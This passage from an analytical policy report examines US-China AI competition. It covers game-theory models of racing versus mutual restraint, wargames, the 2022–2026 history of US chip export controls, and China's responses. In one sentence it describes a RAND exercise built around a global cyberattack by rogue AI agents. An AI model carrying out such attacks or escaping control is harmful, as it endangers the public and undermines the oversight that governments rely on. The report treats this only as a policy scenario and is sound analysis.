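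In this model, a larger c never makes it wise to hold back against a rival that is sure to accelerate, because both countries bear the whole risk as soon as one accelerates. The second adds no further risk by accelerating too. This is a strong assumption, since two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing it could change the result.

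A larger c does reduce the trust the countries need. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than its own gain from accelerating alone divided by c. In the example, that probability must be above 67% if c is 3, but only above 10% if c is 20. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model, this is true only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds the gain from accelerating and each government is confident enough that the other will hold back.

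### What speed does to these incentives

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round, and the game ends when it does. Until then, both countries earn smaller returns from less advanced AI. With this version, they can study whether restraint is easier when AGI is near or far away.

Suppose each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. Let r be the chance that AGI arrives in any round, and let g be how much more a country earns per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. Mutual restraint is stable when

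**[r/(1 − r)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < g.**

Faster progress increases r, which gives the final prize and the risk of catastrophe more weight than the earnings along the way. Whether this helps depends on whether the prize or the risk is larger.

- **The prize outweighs the risk.** With c = 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives. Restraint can survive only if it pays better in the meantime. If it pays 0.5 more per round, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below one third.
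- **The risk outweighs the prize.** With c = 3, accelerating alone brings a net loss of 1 when AGI arrives. It may still pay better in the meantime, for example because faster developers win more customers. If it pays 0.5 more per round, restraint is stable only when the chance of AGI in each round is above one third.

Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round among the conditions that make cooperation easier. That is correct when governments care most about winning, but not when they care most about the danger, because a distant catastrophe has too little weight against today's profits. Fast progress therefore makes restraint harder in the first case and can make it easier in the second.

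Each country can also hold back while threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat can sustain restraint even when c is only 1. Suppose each country earns 1 per round if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. The threat then works if the chance of AGI in each round is below 50%. Above that, AGI will probably arrive before the losses from retaliation outweigh the gain from accelerating first.

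A round in this game lasts as long as it takes to detect cheating and respond. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within a year and rounds last a year, restraint breaks down. If rounds last six months, the chance of AGI arriving in any one round drops to about 37% and restraint holds, even after halving the earnings per round to match the shorter time. In this model, faster detection and response can therefore offset faster AI progress.

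Repetition helps here but makes matters worse in Root's model. It helps when each round offers a new chance to punish a cheater, but can do harm when a country that gets ahead becomes too strong to punish, which is the commitment problem again.

In the RAND model, a country that accelerates improves its odds of being first, but AGI does not arrive any sooner, so the model cannot test Brundage's claim that competition drives the pace of AI progress. Abraham and colleagues also assume that an accelerated project is riskier. If speed and risk were unrelated, the incentives could be quite different.

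### Could a pause be in each country's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure based on expert surveys, and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W is the size of the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1 because losing control of AI could be much worse than missing out on supremacy.

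If its rival is pausing, a state will pause too when

**C > (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1.**

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both pause, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. Racing is more tempting when the prize is large, when the state would otherwise probably lose, and when the extra speed greatly improves its odds. The final 1 appears because a catastrophe also deprives the winner of its prize.

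For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| More uncertain contest (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |

Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be below the lower threshold, and both pause without needing any promises if it would be above the higher one. In between, either outcome is stable and the result depends on trust. This middle range is wide enough that, in the winner-takes-all case, two governments could end up racing even if they think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win is good.

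In Roussel and colleagues' model of a race between two states, σ measures how much luck matters compared with speed. A racing state beats an equally capable pausing state 82% of the time when σ is 0.1, and 68% of the time when it is 0.2. States in the model race less when racing does not improve their odds much. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that more certainty encourages racing. This would be bad news in 2026, since each leap in AI makes superintelligence look more feasible. But that conclusion is less firm, because one of the two states always wins in their equations, which leaves out the possibility that superintelligence can't be built.

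The temptation to race also depends on the gap between the two countries. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, it peaks when one state has a moderate lead, although they describe it as strongest when the states are neck and neck. In the winner-takes-all case, if the frontrunner has a 79% chance of winning, both states race whenever C is below 3.1. If that chance is 90%, the frontrunner will pause even against a racing rival once C is above 1.0, but the laggard will keep racing until C reaches 3.7. Chip controls that turned a moderate American lead into a very large one could therefore make it easier for Washington to pause but harder to persuade Beijing to join.

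The model's "moratorium" is closer to an agreement to proceed carefully than to a ban. When both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, but safely, and gets the prize that neither country would get under a ban.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. They cite polls, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but most of the polling is American and most of the official action dates from 2023 and 2024. That makes it weak evidence of what Chinese leaders now believe, or of how much the US or Chinese government would give up to reduce the risk.

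### What happens when people play

People make the choices in a simulation game, so its designers do not have to assume that everyone is rational. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes one called Intelligence Rising, in which players usually form four teams, some representing governments such as the United States and China. The game's developers found that technology firms generally end up in a race. The firms emphasise safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally, much as Brundage fears. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

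RAND has run its own exercises, in which participants advise the US government during an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports one in which players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Similarly, a larger prize for the winner makes restraint harder in both formal models, the RAND model and the moratorium model.

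Another exercise supports Kreps's concern about uncertainty. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, participants played senior national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to identify who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. If a real government mistakenly blamed its rival for such an attack, a loss of control over AI could lead to conflict between states.

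RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, the game most relevant to the dispute over speed. RAND designed the game to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress, and how their beliefs about the timeline affect the risks they take. RAND describes its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. These may suggest why players attack, but they cannot establish whether shorter timelines make real governments more likely to attack.

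### Why real governments may behave differently

A model can identify the beliefs that would make racing rational, but not whether American and Chinese leaders hold them. Nobody can measure the value of winning or the harm of losing control in the units the equations use. The RAND and moratorium models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that elections can reward American politicians for choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide how fast their companies move, although companies have their own reasons to hurry.

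Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same payoffs and information, though they note that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced systems. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) examines how far China is pursuing AGI rather than useful but less capable systems. If Beijing is not trying to reach AGI first, Washington could rely on a model of two identical racers and prepare for a race that China has not entered, and American acceleration might then persuade Beijing to join.

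War games have different weaknesses. The players know that nobody will die, and they make decisions in hours that would take a government months. Americans who play Chinese leaders may act on American ideas about China. The designers also choose which options to offer, so a game about preventive attacks will probably produce some. If players attack in three games out of ten, the real chance of an attack is not necessarily 30%.

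*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing for any pace of AI progress, since nobody knows how fast it will be. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Resilience would help whether the danger came from prolonged uncertainty or from haste. The countermeasures are riskier because they could worsen the security dilemma.

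## Have leaps in AI capability led to tighter chip export controls?

From 2022 to 2026, the timing of changes to US controls on chip exports to China only loosely fit the idea that leaps in AI capability lead to tighter controls. The first restrictions came before ChatGPT was released, and the Trump administration later loosened the controls while AI was advancing quickly.

### Four years of decisions

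The table lists the main American decisions on China's access to chips alongside five releases that changed what governments or investors thought AI could do: ChatGPT (November 2022), OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), Anthropic's Claude Mythos (April 2026) and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026).

| Date | Decision | Controls became | Event in the previous six months | Other causes |
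|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter | None | Worry about China's military |
| October 2023 | Limits on more chips and more countries | Tighter | None | Redesigned chips, purchases through third countries |
| December 2024 | Further limits on chipmaking | Tighter | None | Effort to hold back Chinese chipmakers |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule, with licensing for most of the world | Tighter | None | Last week of the Biden administration |
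| Spring 2025 | Curbs on Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | R1 | Gap in the 2023 limits |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the diffusion rule | Looser | R1 | Lobbying, relations with other countries |
| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again | Looser | R1 | Trade talks, lobbying |
| September 2025 | Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | Tighter | None | Evasion through subsidiaries |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of that extension | Looser | None | Trade talks |
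| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opening to H200 sales | Looser | None | Competition with Chinese chipmakers, revenue |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies abroad | Clearer | Mythos | Confusion since May 2025 |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, licences for five more countries | Tighter | Kimi K3 | Megaspeed scandal, pressure from the Treasury and Congress |

Two of the seven restrictions and two of the four relaxations came within about six months of one of these events. Twelve decisions are too few for a statistical test, but the restrictions do not cluster after the leaps.

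The result also depends on which events count as leaps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. If o1 counts, the rules of December 2024 and January 2025 also came within six months of a leap. By 2026 strong models were coming out so often that almost any decision would have come soon after one. Dates alone therefore can't show whether leaps led to tighter controls, and it helps to look at what each rule covered, what reasons officials gave for it and when they started work on it.

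### Rules that came before the leaps

BIS issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT was released. They were meant to stop China from getting chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal analysis of the rules. AI was part of this concern from the start, and officials were acting on a forecast of what computing power would do for China's military.

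The October 2023 rules came seven months after GPT-4, but their details have more to do with Nvidia's product range than with GPT-4. The 2022 rules had identified restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then dropped connection speed as a test and adopted performance density, which measures computing power relative to the size of the chip. BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries, by Mondaq's count, to stop purchases through intermediaries. The rules also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the purpose was to make the 2022 controls more effective.

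Limits on chip exports have repeatedly been followed by workarounds and then new limits. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules, and the H20 became the next chip in dispute.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security targeted China's ability to make its own chips. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives future weapons and AI as reasons. Controls on chip factories take years to have their full effect, so they are a poor response to any particular AI model, but they make sense for a government that expects AI to keep improving.

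The AI diffusion rule of 15 January 2025 was the most ambitious of these measures. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) explains that the rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while arms-embargoed countries such as China stayed cut off. Most other countries could import chips for ordinary purposes but faced extra scrutiny, or a ban, when they wanted enough for very large computing clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

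A day later BIS published new procedures to help chip factories and packaging companies check whether they were making restricted AI chips. Both rules reflect concern about where AI was heading, but the end of the Biden administration on 20 January explains their timing better than any advance in AI. DeepSeek released R1 that same day, too late to influence either rule.

### What followed DeepSeek's R1

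R1 was a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public models, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. American technology shares fell sharply. People who doubted the controls saw R1 as evidence that China could build strong AI despite them. Supporters could reply that the controls had come too late, since DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023.

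Washington tightened some controls in the following months. On 25 March it added 80 organisations to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* shows that 12 were added for developing AI, supercomputers or AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military industry. The other additions had more to do with hypersonic weapons, nuclear work, missiles and other military concerns.

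The curb on the H20 that spring is easier to connect with R1. Reasoning models such as R1 do a lot of computing for each answer, which benefits from plenty of fast memory. The H20 was much slower than the H100 but had this kind of memory. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, stressed this point. R1 may therefore have made the H20 look more dangerous than it had in 2023, when Nvidia designed it.

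Any such effect did not last. The administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July, and by August it had arranged to take a share of the revenue. In May, it had announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before companies would have had to comply. BIS said the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The same day, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. Washington was therefore loosening its worldwide limits while staying strict on China, at least in its guidance.

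Chinese progress also gave opponents of the controls a better argument. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* reports that seven Republican senators wanted to drop the diffusion rule because it would drive customers to cheap Chinese substitutes. Senator Todd Young, another Republican, worried that blocking the H20 could help Chinese companies. This argument becomes more persuasive as Chinese alternatives improve, so a leap by a rival can lead to looser controls even if everyone in Washington agrees that the rival is dangerous.

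As a compromise, Moolenaar proposed letting American companies sell China chips only slightly better than the best it could make in large numbers. This limit would rise automatically as Chinese chipmaking improved, but progress in Chinese AI models would not change it unless that progress also made officials rethink the formula.

### Why Washington opened sales of the H200

Allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China is the clearest case against the idea that AI progress leads to tighter controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow the sales, with the government taking 25%. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), Trump reasoned that the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips.

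The rule that BIS issued in January ended a presumption that it would deny such applications, and it now considers them case by case. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a guide for exporters, the main conditions are:

- Sales of a chip to China cannot exceed half of its sales to American customers for use in the United States.
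- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who rent the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test each shipment in the United States.

The White House also put a 25% tariff on imports of chips in this class but exempted most domestic uses. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the tariff lets the government collect its share.

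An H200 has the same computing power as an H100 but more memory. If each of the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 counts as one H100-equivalent, they would add almost 80% to Epoch AI's count of China's chips at the end of 2025. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists approvals of 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon regards as linked to China's military.

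Very few of the chips seem to have arrived. About ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s by May, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very small. The large orders that Mathur describes were still listed as "not shipped" when the committee published its data in November. Policy therefore changed much more than China's computing power did. But even if the chips never shipped, the approvals are evidence of how Washington reacts to AI progress, because they show what American officials were willing to sell.

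### Leaps that led to limits on models instead

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was unusually good at hacking. This leap led to limits on foreign access to the most capable models. Such limits are a more direct response than chip controls to the fear that a rival will misuse an existing model, because denying chips only affects what the rival can train or run later.

Chip policy changed little in the months after Mythos. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips even when they buy through subsidiaries in other countries. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) notes that this requirement dates from November 2023. After BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, companies had become unsure whether the requirement still applied.

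*The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached Chinese companies this way, although the estimate comes from a single source in the supply chain. An anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington before BIS acted. Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had. This evidence suggests the guidance was meant to fix a mistake from the year before, and none of it mentions Mythos.

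In July BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips in the country without a licence. It cited the UAE's support for American security interests and its promised investment in American data centres. This was the most visible new decision on chips in the three months after Mythos, and it made exports easier, though to a partner country.

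Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, raises a similar problem. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build Kimi K3. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation.

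China's government has rejected such accusations and credits its own research and investment. Some experts also doubt that Fable could have been Kimi K3's main source, because the two models came out so close together. If distillation did play a large part, chip controls would address it only indirectly, because a developer needs chips to train on the copied outputs but gets the outputs through ordinary accounts. In Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the outlet's technology editor recommends better defences because borders do not stop software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead raised the possibility of sanctions and the Entity List, which would make an accusation of copying models a reason to deny a company chips.

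### Kimi K3, Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

The November 2026 rule on remote access is the best evidence that a leap in AI capability can lead to tighter controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed well on coding and agent tests, and its release set off another fall in American technology shares. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used similar hardware in Thailand, possibly to train its models.

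In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that officials were preparing a new control. Kimi K3 was one of the reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, which relays the report. The report came more than two months before the scandal that many accounts treat as the rule's cause. The rule's contents are also consistent with Kimi K3's influence, because it covers rented computing and introduces new licences for five countries, including Thailand.

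The first part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share resources are counted together. The limit is strict compared with the diffusion rule, which had allowed orders of up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence.

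Second, exporters need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up with Chinese users. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the first requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad. Operators that were serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

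Work on some of these ideas began before Kimi K3, which probably made an existing proposal more urgent. The January rule on the H200 already required exporters to identify remote users in certain countries. Morgan Lewis read this as a possible sign that BIS was rethinking its policy on rented computing after criticism from Congress. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider did not send the customer any chips or software. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it.

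The scandal concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 over possible export violations, and the Justice Department is now investigating too. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after some of its attempts to inspect shipments failed. Megaspeed denies that it illegally sent chips to China.

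On 12 November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. China denies the allegation. The next day Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had delayed action against Megaspeed, and BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November.

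Officials could hardly have drafted a 132-page rule in four days, and the August report shows that they had started much earlier. The scandal better explains why the rule came out that week. In August, officials planned to show it to trade groups as early as September, and without the scandal it might have stayed in draft longer. An earlier proposal for licensing tiers, in March 2026, lasted little more than a week before the Commerce Department withdrew it under industry pressure.

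Nvidia reinstated Huang later in November, and on 3 December he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had never knowingly helped them. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports him saying that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, opening the hearing by describing a global race "to control machine intelligence". Fear of losing an AI race helps explain why the committee cared so much about smuggled chips, but Huang was there because of a scandal about one customer.

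### How well the other explanations fit

**Trade bargaining** best explains some of the reversals. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later, following trade negotiations with China, it suspended the change for a year, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) recounts. No change in AI could account for both decisions. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) also links that summer's softer approach to the search for leverage in trade talks. Trump has suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid escalating tensions with China.

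But the administration released the remote access rule just as Trump was leaving to meet President Xi Jinping. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing before such meetings. If bargaining can explain both concessions and new restrictions before a meeting, it doesn't predict which will come, though it does imply that Washington will be willing to trade restrictions away.

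**Chipmakers' lobbying** is consistent with the loosening of controls in 2025 and the withdrawn proposal of March 2026. Nvidia and Oracle both criticised the diffusion rule, and an Oracle executive mocked it for putting Israel and Yemen in the same group. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, suspected that company bosses had talked Trump into allowing sales of the H20. The government's share of the revenue may have been another incentive. Moolenaar objected that such deals give the government a reason to grant licences.

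Nvidia has wanted to sell to China throughout, however, so that alone cannot explain why the US government sometimes allowed sales and sometimes blocked them. The company could not prevent the 2022 and 2023 rules, the H20 curb or the remote access rule. Lobbying seems to matter most when the administration already has another reason to loosen controls, or when a restriction is still a draft.

BIS promised in May 2025 to replace the diffusion rule but did not do so until November 2026. The split between the Treasury and Commerce helps explain the delay. According to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Bessent said the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. Commerce controlled the decision, and the New York Times reported that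 Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on chip sales.

When BIS finally issued the remote access rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, told the South China Morning Post that it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule. The scandal had weakened Commerce, which may be why the other agencies prevailed that week. Kimi K3 could have strengthened their case in the months before, but it did not give them the power to issue a rule.

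The dispute went beyond a split between hawks at the Treasury and doves at Commerce, because officials in the same administration described the limit on chip sales to China differently. Bessent said Trump had made clear that China should not get chips better than the H100, although Trump had approved sales of the more powerful H200 almost a year earlier.

**Pressure from Congress** was constant but had little effect until the scandal. Members of both parties objected to the H20 sales in July 2025, and leading Democrats demanded details of the H200 licences that December, but the administration went ahead both times. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the administration announced the chip tariff in January 2026, hours after a House hearing on winning the AI race.

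Congress gained more influence once it could connect the policy to a specific failure. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Congress obtained Huang's testimony and that the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not testify on 17 December. Further controls, including the Chip Security Act, now have support in both parties. If they pass, lawmakers will probably cite the AI race, but the Megaspeed case may have influenced their votes just as much.

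### Timing and content

AI capability explains the content of the controls better than their timing. Washington restricts the chips that are most useful for AI, and its limits depend on how much computing power a buyer could put together. The November rule exempts data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing only for recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. The exemption does not apply to systems that generate new content. Officials are evidently more worried about generative AI, which has improved so much since 2022.

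Yet seven months after Mythos, the same rule abolished the diffusion rule's control on model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, and the government had other ways to limit access to models. Still, if more dangerous models simply led to more export controls, we would not expect the government to remove one.

The timing of most decisions had more immediate causes than AI progress, such as a new workaround, a trade negotiation, a change of president or a scandal. Kimi K3 is the strongest exception, because reports linked it to a draft rule within weeks and the final rule addressed the way Moonshot had allegedly got its computing power. R1 may be a weaker exception. Both were Chinese models that appeared to show a failure of American controls. None of the evidence connects a new chip restriction to an advance by an American laboratory, even though American models were more capable.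 Chip policy seems to depend more on what a leap reveals about China's access to chips than on the size of the leap.

Greater AI capability also need not push policy in one direction. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe three goals of American policy on AI exports: control over the technology, promotion of American products and leverage over other governments. As AI becomes more valuable, each goal becomes more important, because denying chips to a rival does more harm, selling them earns more money and offering them wins larger concessions. Control usually had priority under Biden, while the Trump administration has moved between all three.

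The remote access rule will test whether the administration's fear of Chinese AI now outweighs its interest in trade. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, and BIS will judge each application separately. If the administration approves most applications, or suspends the rule in the next round of trade talks as it did with the subsidiaries rule, the restriction prompted by Kimi K3 will have been about as short-lived as the one that followed R1.

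## How does China respond, and what does that do to American leverage?

American chip controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to train the strongest AI models. China has responded by making more of its own chips, limiting purchases of American ones and threatening to cut off minerals that American industry needs. The US government can deny or track only chips its rules cover, so its leverage shrinks as China relies more on other chips.

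### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The Institute for Progress estimates China's AI compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. That is about four times Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025, partly because it is more recent and includes smuggled and rented chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports the institute's estimate that renting abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggling another fifth. Together, these two channels, which Washington is now trying to close, provide over two fifths of Chinese compute.

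Rented chips matter even more for training frontier models, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute usable for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These estimates are rough, and in April ChinaTalk put rented chips' share of all Chinese compute at more than a third. Nearly all the rented capacity that researchers can trace to likely Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, which should make the November 2026 rule on remote access easier to enforce.

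Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

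Zhipu, another leading developer, has already missed its planned November date for its GLM-5.5 model. The rule probably explains little of this, since it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, and it lets existing services continue until February. American companies have also made distillation harder. Kyle Chan told VOA that this mainly affects the later stages of training and updates to existing models, while losing rented chips affects the long initial training runs behind new flagship models. The smaller Chinese developers lose money and need new models to attract investors, so a delay can leave them without the funds for the next model.

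Chinese developers were gloomy in November but not despairing. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined short-term effect of the chip and distillation measures a "total lockdown", though he described the mood as worried rather than depressed. Companies that build applications on existing models barely noticed, because few of them train their own. Investors bet that the controls would hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the rule came out, shares in the developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6%, while shares in SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%.

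In ChinaTalk's model, for every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops, Chinese developers would reach a given level of frontier compute a little over a month later by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop about half of that rented compute to gain the United States the six months in the article's title. Two gaps could prevent that. First, the rule exempts computing for recommendation systems, and the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Second, Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, warns in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that their business could move from Johor to the Washington suburbs.

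China's AI progress before 2026 is a reason to doubt forecasts of a sharp slowdown. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, although they may have made it harder to serve many users. DeepSeek, for example, had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it had too few chips. But Chinese developers made much of their later progress with rented chips, so their record shows how well they coped with controls that had a large gap.

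### Building chips at home

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Half would be from its new Ascend 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that demand has pushed up the price of one version, the 950PR, by about 20%.

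Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and notes that Huawei's 950PR still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. UDN puts the gap at about four times. Huawei also makes far fewer chips, so Epoch AI estimates that its total output of computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

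Huawei can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made deliberately generous assumptions in which Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing power still falls from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is also making more chips and improving them.

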